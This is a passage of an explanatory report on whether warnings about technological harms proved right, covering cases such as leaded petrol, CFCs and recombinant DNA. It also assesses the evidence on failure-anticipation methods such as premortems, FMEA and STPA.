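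The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965. He had needed extremely clean samples to work out the age of the Earth, and noticed that lead contaminated almost everything. He and his colleagues estimated that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their ancestors had before industry, so Kehoe's farmers had been exposed too.

American companies and regulators acted partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit to new cars. In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce lead. The industry sued, and lost on appeal in 1976. Over the next four years refiners halved their use of lead, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Japan had acted earlier, according to a history from the Oxford Lead Symposium. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for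 cars, stopped in 2021.

Needleman was not a neutral historian. In 1979 he had found that children with more lead in their teeth tended to have lower IQs, and the lead industry attacked him for it. But *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, also describes the warnings of the 1920s and the later fall in blood lead.

Henderson was right about both the harm and how slowly people would notice it, but he could not have proved it in 1925, because nobody had followed people exposed to small doses for many years. Whether a ban was justified then depended on the alternatives. Midgley himself had driven a car on petrol with 30% alcohol in 1921 and praised the mixture, though he thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. The case for more research was much stronger, since it would have cost little and the committee had asked for it. Trial and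 error depends on observing harm after a technology is in use. That observation failed here, partly because a pollutant that reaches everyone leaves no unexposed group for comparison, as Kehoe's studies show.

### A harm that nobody imagined

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, and they replaced refrigerants such as ammonia that could injure people. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere. There, sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

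The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The European Environment Agency calls this discovery serendipitous because it came from research with another purpose. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later agreed to phase them out. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

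The ozone case is a success for correcting mistakes after they happen, but luck had a lot to do with it. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that if companies had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, ozone would probably have vanished over the whole planet in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to understand why.

The European Environment Agency argues that people could have been more careful with CFCs even without foreseeing the ozone hole. They knew that CFCs were new to nature, lasted a very long time and would spread everywhere, so any problem would take many years to go away. This is a good reason to monitor such substances but a weaker reason to ban them, because nobody has counted how many substances with these properties turned out to be harmless, and a ban on CFCs would have kept people using more dangerous refrigerators.

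### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A false alarm is a warning that led to protective action against a risk that proved absent or negligible. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called false alarms. They found 88 and judged that four of them were false alarms.

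Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, explain the definition. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must also have given scientists at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk, which on the scale they used means at least 67%. The four cases that passed were:

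| Case | What American officials did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight | Planned for more maize in 1971, in case a crop disease returned | The disease did much less damage than the year before |
| Swine flu | Began to vaccinate the whole population in 1976 | No epidemic came |
| Saccharin | Required a cancer warning on the sweetener in 1977 | It causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently not in people |
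| Food irradiation | Withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no other foods for years | Reviews from 1981 onwards found irradiated food safe to eat |

Two of the four were warnings about a disease, not a technology. Hansen and Tickner sorted the other 84 cases into five groups:

| Group | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests |
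| Undecided | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarms without regulation | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics of caution ignored waste and cost |
| Trade-offs between risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |

This definition leaves out some serious mistakes. The MMR scare led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it doesn't count because no health agency restricted the vaccine. The definition also excludes strict action against a real but tiny risk. In 1990 the French company Perrier recalled its bottled water because it contained traces of benzene, which causes leukaemia. American officials estimated that drinking half a litre a day for life would raise a person's risk of cancer by about one in a million. Hansen and Tickner list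 this as a real risk, but a critic could reasonably have called the recall an overreaction.

### Cox's objection

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) praised the idea of measuring how often precaution is mistaken but objected to Hansen and colleagues' method. He argued that they called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, they sometimes relied on the lack of a known safe dose or on regulators' deliberately pessimistic estimates, and sometimes treated a statistical link between a substance and a disease as proof that the substance caused the disease. He wrote that even a nonexistent risk could be classified as real under these standards.

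The criteria support him, since a case could count as a real risk if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it. The standards of proof are also uneven, because classifying a case as a false alarm requires high confidence that there was no harm, which is hard to get. By the time of the 2013 chapter, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

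The table covers only the risks that Hansen and Tickner called real, undecided or false, and shows how the result changes if some of their verdicts are wrong.

| Assumption | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts are right, leaving out undecided cases | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| A quarter of the "real" risks were false | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Half of the undecided risks were false | 20 of 64 | 31% |
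| Both | 27 of 64 | 42% |

Cox's objection therefore makes the figure of four much too uncertain to use as a count of all false alarms. The critics' lists are still flawed, because they include several well-established dangers, such as lung cancer from other people's smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner also made mistakes in the other direction, listing the link between BSE and the human disease vCJD as undecided although the agency's first volume treats BSE as a missed warning. They concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

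A bigger problem is how the cases were selected. Hansen and colleagues started with cases that critics had already chosen as examples of overreaction, and the 2001 volume started with warnings that people had missed. Even with better verdicts on each case, comparing the two collections can't show which mistake is more common, so Hansen and Tickner have no good basis for saying that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

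### Checking old alarms thirty years later

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 health alarms, dating from 1948 to 1971, from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on controversies about technology, many of which were still unsettled at the time. He then checked the alarms against about 30 years of further research. According to a review of Mazur's book in the magazine *Resources*, 18 were valid and 13 were not.

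That makes 58% right. With only 31 cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from 41% to 74%, even if Lawless had picked them at random. He picked public controversies, so the figure doesn't cover warnings that never reached the news. It is still far from the four in 88 that Hansen and colleagues accepted, partly because Mazur did not require regulators to have acted. Mazur also judged some alarms differently, calling the American cranberry scare of 1959 a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided.

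Mazur found that alarms from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity an alarm received made no difference to how often it was right. Judged by its source, Mansfield Clark's warning about lead would have done well, but Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, *Silent Spring*, would not, because she wrote it as a journalist and citizen. The source of a warning is therefore useful for deciding which warnings to examine first, but not for rejecting the rest.

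### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

Nuclear scientists tried to foresee disasters before their tests, with mixed results. Before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, they examined Edward Teller's worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller assumed that nitrogen fuses about as readily as they thought possible, and still found that the radiation losses would exceed the energy from fusion at any temperature.

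The scientists could rule out this disaster even though they couldn't predict how strong the explosion would be. In a betting pool before the Trinity test, their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tonnes of TNT. The result was a little over 20,000 tonnes.

The Castle Bravo explosion of March 1954 was much stronger than scientists had predicted, which was dangerous because they had used the prediction to decide how large an area to clear. They had discounted lithium-7, which made up over half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7, producing more neutrons and tritium, another fusion fuel. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) recounts how fallout on a Japanese fishing boat set off a protest movement against atmospheric nuclear tests, which American and Soviet leaders agreed to stop in 1963.

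The Trinity calculation was safer because the physicists chose assumptions that made disaster look more likely, so most errors would not have changed the conclusion. The Castle Bravo scientists relied on a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction. They could have calculated how large the explosion would be if lithium-7 contributed, but only if somebody had noticed that their safety depended on it not contributing. Two famous calculations can't show how often such forecasts succeed, but they suggest that ruling out one specific disaster is easier than predicting exactly what will happen.

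### Judging warnings after the fact

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told a result rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Historians who know that leaded petrol did harm may find Henderson's warning more convincing than a reasonable listener would have in 1925.

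Hindsight also leads people to confuse good decisions with good outcomes. In the swine flu case, a new virus had infected soldiers at an army base and killed one, and scientists knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. The programme was to cost $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, it was worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. The decision may still have been a reasonable bet, although one adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer.

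By 1951, American medical associations had endorsed adding fluoride to drinking water, although the government had not finished a ten-year trial. Mazur calls this reckless by today's standards and doubts that regulators would now approve fluoridation on the same evidence. Later research strengthened the case for its safety, but that doesn't show that its endorsers had been careful.

Warnings that people heeded, Merton's self-defeating predictions, are the hardest to judge. In 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, the American writer Joseph Bast and two co-authors listed the ozone layer among their examples of exaggerated fears. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. The safety rules that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic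 engineering are also hard to judge, because an absence of accidents could mean that the rules worked or that there was little danger.

Comparing places that acted on a warning with places that did not can sometimes show whether the warning was right. Before 2000, many governments and companies spent heavily on fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so the comparison doesn't show that all of the spending was unnecessary.

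### What a fair sample would need

For a fairer answer, a researcher could take a random sample of technologies from, say, 1950 to 1980 and search the records of the time for every warning about them. Starting with technologies instead of warnings would include harms that nobody predicted. For each warning, the researcher would need to record the predicted harm, its timing and its severity before checking what happened. People who did not know the outcome could then judge how credible the warning had been, and the researcher could apply the same standard of proof to harm and to safety.

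Random sampling of this kind is feasible. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000, compared how Europe and the United States had regulated them, and found neither side consistently more cautious. They measured how strict the rules were, not whether the warnings were right. Garnett and Parsons (2017), who mention this study in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found no clear rule about how much evidence justified precaution. A researcher would therefore have to set their own threshold for credible warnings.

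A sample of about 400 warnings would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share that were right. Even a perfect sample would be little help in estimating the risk that humanity destroys itself. Nobody would be left to record a correct warning of that outcome, so historians would find no correct warnings of this kind whether the danger had been large or small.

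## Do methods for imagining failure work?

Historians struggle to judge old warnings because they already know what happened. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking people to look for faults in a plan, with or without a particular method, and comparing the results. A method could help in four ways:

1. People list more failures.
2. They list failures that are real.
3. They change the plan or design.
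4. Fewer accidents happen.

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A team can list fifty failures and miss the one that matters, or find it and fail to convince the manager. Many experiments have measured only how many failures people list, because that takes an afternoon and counting accidents can take years.

### The premortem

A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. The American psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

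1. The team learns the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every possible reason, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, everyone in turn reads out one new reason, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

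The whole exercise takes about an hour, according to *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout from the American National Weather Service (NWS).

Because everyone in a premortem has been told to find flaws, pointing one out is less likely to seem disloyal than it would in an ordinary meeting. Klein describes a premortem held by a team preparing software for military planners. A man who had said nothing during a long first meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

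In this case the premortem brought out something people in the room already knew. That can be very useful. At Three Mile Island, for example, an engineer knew about the danger before the accident. But a premortem could not have warned the makers of CFCs about the ozone layer, because nobody knew the chemistry in the 1930s.

### Thirty per cent more of what?

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining that an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Other publications have repeated the claim, including *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for software designers.

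Collins's *The premortem* reports a weaker result from the experiment. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons, four of them real, but lists thirteen with a premortem. If the three extra reasons are all far-fetched, the team has more reasons to check but no more real ones.

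The best evidence that premortems uncover real risks comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also more likely to name the unexpected problems that had occurred in it. This is a good test, though it covers only one plan and about twenty teams.

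### Less confident, but more accurate?

Other experiments measured how premortems affect confidence. Collins reports that in 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

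Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students who assessed a plan for responding to a computer security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not show this fall. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in a group made no clear difference.

Nobody carried out these plans, so the experiments can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Lower confidence would probably be more accurate for the railway planners in Flyvbjerg's data, who tended to underestimate costs. But a premortem could make people lose faith in a good plan.

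*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem were less overconfident, especially compared with people who imagined success. But they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Participants worked alone on their own goals, so teams might behave differently. Still, a leader running a premortem could ask which of the listed causes the team can prevent.

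It is unclear how many reasons for failure people should be asked to list. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure around the time of an exam. The effect of listing thoughts depended on how easily they came to mind as well as on their content. Someone who struggles to name twelve ways to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. However, in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce the finding that listing reasons for doing badly corrects overconfidence about an exam.

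### Giving each failure a score

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is slower and more systematic. A team draws a chart of a process or machine and lists how each step or part could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

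For example, a company that makes electric garage doors might produce this table:

| Failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worn rail makes the door jam | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |
| A failed sensor lets the door close on a child | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| A flat battery stops the remote control from working | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |

The list is useful because the engineers might notice that nothing alerts the owner when the sensor fails, and make the door test the sensor before every closing. If that reduced the difficulty of detection from 8 to 2, the risk priority number would fall to 40. But the table also gives higher priority to a door that jams than to one that crushes a child.

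The problem is that the scores rank failures without showing how far apart they are. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) defines some scores on one probability scale: 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 makes a failure six times as frequent and raises the risk priority number by 60%, while going from 8 to 9 makes it eight or nine times as frequent but raises the number by only 12.5%.

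Multiplying also hides differences in severity. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 on both other scales gets 192. A failure that scores 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the other scales also gets 192, although it does far more harm when it happens. If both become one point more severe, the milder failure rises to 256 and the worse one only to 216. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that puts severity first. A team that has real figures, such as accidents per year and injuries per accident, can multiply those instead.

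### Two teams, one process

Shebl and colleagues also tested whether teams find the right failures. In 2009, staff from two hospitals in the same English health service trust formed two teams, which separately analysed how their hospitals gave patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams agreed on the main steps of the process, but an earlier paper by the same researchers reported that only a minority of the failures they listed appeared on both lists.

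A small overlap suggests that both teams missed a lot. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. If one team finds *a* failures, another independently finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is roughly

*N = a × b / m*

If two teams each list 40 failures and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 160, but the teams have found only 70. If 32 were on both lists, the estimate would be 50, and they would have found 48. The true total may be higher than the estimate because both teams tend to notice the same obvious failures, or lower because they can describe the same failure in different words.

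The researchers then compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. With so few incidents, the true share could easily be anywhere from 39% to 77%. Seven of the nine incidents the teams had not anticipated involved a missed dose, the most common problem overall. The teams scored most of the failures they listed as likely to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. But hospital staff don't report every mistake, so the teams may have been closer to the truth about frequency.

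A long list of possible failures can give false reassurance. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, staff in one hospital listed 378 possible failures in their intensive care unit and judged 18 unacceptable. Staff in another hospital listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The study concluded that the method could identify "all potential failure modes", but nobody had checked what the lists left out. Hurried teams are likely to list what they already know. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, a radiotherapy paper, short discussions produced mostly failures familiar from daily work.

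Teams can reduce the gaps in their lists of possible failures by combining lists from several groups and checking them against past incidents. A company with a completely new technology can only combine lists, because it has no incident reports yet.

### Asking about commands instead of parts

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure that goes with Leveson's theory of accidents. The analysts first name the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally how each unsafe command could come about. For the command to open a train's doors, the questions might produce these answers:

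| Question | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command when it is needed? | Passengers can't escape from a fire |
| What if someone gives it when it is unsafe? | The doors open while the train is moving fast |
| What if it comes too early or too late? | The doors open just before the train reaches the platform |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The doors are still open as the train leaves |

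The doors might open on a moving train because a sensor wrongly indicates that it has stopped. They might also open in a tunnel without any part breaking, because the software was designed to open them whenever the train stops. Asking about missing commands would probably have prompted the hospital teams to consider missed doses.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They trained 21 students and divided them into three groups of seven. Each group analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of collisions, using a different method each time. The groups wrote down the safety requirements they found, meaning the rules that the software must follow. The results, averaged over the three systems, were:

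| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of types of requirement covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took about 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per hour of work. The experiment had just nine group reports, all by students with little experience of safety work. The researchers counted the requirements without checking whether they were correct or would prevent an accident, so the results show that STPA's list was longer and more varied, but not whether it was better.

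Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aircraft safety process on an example wheel brake system. Using STPA, they found hazards that the standard process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. STPA is meant to find such hazards, but the comparison is weaker evidence because Leveson invented the method. An independent test would give the same design to teams trained in each method and check their lists against faults later found in the design.

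STPA also depends on the diagram. Analysts who forget to include the maintenance crew won't ask which of the crew's actions could be dangerous. The popular fishbone method, in which people sort possible causes into categories, has a similar weakness. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, warns that the fishbone method's results depend on the categories chosen and that it does not suit risks in which events interact in complex ways.

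### Do researchers consider the consequences of their work?

Engineers analysing a train door know what it is for, but scientists often have to consider uses that other people will invent later. In 2023 Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers and found that most thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The researchers had no established procedure for it, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. In *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026), Palmås, Benner and colleagues similarly complain that research in general often reduces foresight to "speculative add-ons".

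In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement about its possible good and bad effects on society. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements and found that they differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected all of the statements, concluded that researchers needed better incentives and clearer guidance. The conference replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021.

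These studies examined what researchers wrote in their statements, but not whether they were right. The statements would now be good material for testing that, because researchers wrote them before they could know the outcome. They also had to write one whether or not they expected any harm, so the collection is not limited to famous warnings.

Language models can also suggest harms. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave a language model and paid online participants short scenarios in which an AI system misbehaved, and asked what harm might follow. Across 4,113 answers about five uses of AI, the two sources together gave a more varied set of harms than either alone. In 2024 Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, a program that shows developers news about past AI incidents and harms suggested by a language model. After using it, the 42 participants were better at identifying possible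 harms on their own. Neither study measured which harms later occurred.

Forecasting tests measure accuracy, but forecasting is a different skill from imagining failure. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, cites an experiment in which help from a language model made human forecasters 23% more accurate. Forecasters estimate the chance of an event that somebody has already described, so better forecasting does not help with a harm that nobody has thought of.

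### Experiments on technologies that do not exist

*The Science Fiction Science Method* proposes simulating a future technology to test how people will behave with it. Researchers would change one feature of the simulation at a time and measure what volunteers do. In early studies of self-driving cars, which the paper gives as an example, people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in a crash but preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. Rules that followed the public's moral views could therefore have made the cars harder to sell.

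In other experiments about ten years ago, volunteers played cooperation games with computer programs. They cooperated less with cooperative programs than with people because they thought it was acceptable to exploit a machine. Many companies now use AI agents to deal with customers, so researchers can check whether people treat those agents the same way.

According to the proposal, such experiments have the unusual weakness that the world in which their results would need to hold does not exist yet and may never exist. People are also bad at predicting their own feelings, even in familiar situations. The method suits harms caused by how people behave rather than by chemistry or physics.

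### From a list to fewer accidents

Several methods help people list more failures, and the torpedo experiment and the hospital incidents show that some of those failures are real. There is much less evidence that people then act on what they find. The torpedo teams improved their plans on paper, but Gandhi's participants did no more than anyone else. In a small field test, 52 army cadets committed fewer fouls in timed exercises when their teams held a premortem than when they used the standard military method, and planning took no longer.

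Showing that a method prevents accidents is harder still, and not all hospital studies of FMEA test for this. *Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique*, a systematic review, describes a study in a neonatal intensive care unit that followed every step of FMEA but didn't report its effects. Rare accidents are also hard to study. Suppose 1% of projects have a serious accident and a method would halve that figure. A researcher would need about 4,700 projects with the method and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A method's effect on common mistakes, such as missed doses, would be much easier to test.

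This evidence is enough to support looking for possible failures before acting, because doing so can be very cheap. A one-hour premortem with ten people whose time is worth $100 an hour costs $1,000. If the plan has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and the team would find and fix only 2% of such faults, the premortem is still worth doing when the fault would cost more than $500,000.

The evidence gives some support to the view that builders have a duty to search for failures, and suggests that they should use more than one team and more than one method. That duty also requires tests that try to produce the harm, since imagining failures can only suggest which tests to run.

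In these experiments, two trained teams missed the most common mistake in their own hospitals, so a completed list of failures is poor proof of safety. The experiments don't show whether regulators should assume a product is dangerous until its maker has shown otherwise.

Methods for imagining failure also don't justify acting on the worse forecast whenever forecasts conflict. In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed and the team then looks for causes, so it will produce reasons for failure even when the plan is sound. A government that treated each of those reasons as a credible forecast would have grounds to stop almost any project.

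## What happened when biologists tried to foresee harm?

A premortem usually deals with a single plan, but since the 1970s biologists have several times tried to foresee what a whole new technique might do. Each time, they also had to decide whether to stop using it while they found out. One pause lasted seven months, and another lasted three years without settling the dispute that led to it.

### A pause on recombinant DNA

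In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria got into people. Berg thought the danger was small but couldn't rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

Other researchers soon began to join DNA from different species, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. Nobody had fallen ill from it, and biologists were alarmed only because they reasoned that a gut bacterium with a dangerous new gene might escape from a laboratory and spread. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, describes how participants at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere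 to put off the experiments that worried them most, and researchers seem to have complied.

Some biologists had already complained about the drawbacks of caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at a smaller meeting on tumour viruses in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. He thought researchers who believed in their mission should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died.

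In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to end the pause, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments on an ordinary laboratory bench. Riskier ones needed a more secure room, a weakened strain of bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, or both. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization influenced the rules on both sides of the Atlantic.

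Making a weakened strain was harder than expected. Roy Curtiss and his team in Alabama altered bacteria so that they needed a nutrient available only in the laboratory. Some bacteria survived without it by producing a sticky coat, so the team had to remove that ability too. Meanwhile, researchers at NIH tested the feared harm directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to loosen its guidelines substantially in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

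### Needless fear or prudent testing?

James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it because he thought the danger was imaginary. Berg continued to defend the conference and believed it had earned the public's trust. No known disaster has come from this research, which is consistent with both views.

The tests are better evidence than the clean record. They suggest that the original fear was greatly exaggerated, but nobody could know this until someone ran them. This supports the pause, which lasted seven months, more than the 1976 guidelines, which stayed strict for about three years. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it couldn't get the required containment at home. The trip failed. Genentech, which had avoided the strictest rules by building its gene from chemicals, produced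 human insulin the same year.

Local rules may even have helped the industry. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 while a panel of residents studied them, and then allowed them under a city law. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) argues that such local regulation enabled the biotechnology industry around Boston, now the densest in the world. This is probably partly because a company could find out in advance what the city would allow. But Boston also had Harvard, MIT and rich investors, so its success can't show what the rules contributed.

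About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Some held a "burial ceremony" for the first conference on the beach, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that scientists could keep the work under control in 1975 because very few people did it. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and he thinks the stakes are much higher. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the first meeting's legacy was its model of scientists regulating themselves, more than any specific rule.

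GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the first Asilomar conference considered the safety of the tools but excluded their possible abuse and the genetic alteration of people. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, criticizes the anniversary meeting for producing no joint statement.

Weiner's complaint is fair, although the narrow agenda probably made agreement easier. A laboratory can test whether bacteria infect a mouse, but not whether a government will misuse them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly used genetic engineering in a large weapons programme.

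In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with ones that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

### Modified crops and the argument from ruin

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996. Taleb and colleagues think the crops carry a risk of global ruin, so they would ban them unless their safety is nearly certain. But in 2016, after two decades of use, a committee of the American National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. It also compared disease trends in North America with those in western Europe, where people eat much less of this food, and found no difference that it could attribute to the crops. Researchers who studied leaded petrol could not make this kind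 of comparison, because everyone had breathed the lead.

This is strong evidence against common harms but weak evidence against a very rare catastrophe, as Taleb and colleagues would point out. Still, their rule requires an analysis of how the harm could spread across the world. One possible way is through too many farmers planting genetically similar crops. In 1970, southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of American maize because most of the crop shared one vulnerable trait. Breeders had spread that trait by ordinary methods, so the remedy is to plant more varied crops, whether or not they are genetically modified.

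Farmers can also stop planting a crop, but removing it from the food supply takes time. Regulators had approved a genetically modified maize called StarLink only for animal feed because they could not rule out allergic reactions in people. In 2000, it was found in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, and traces of the maize remained in the grain supply for years. Government tests on people who reported reactions found no sign that the maize had caused them.

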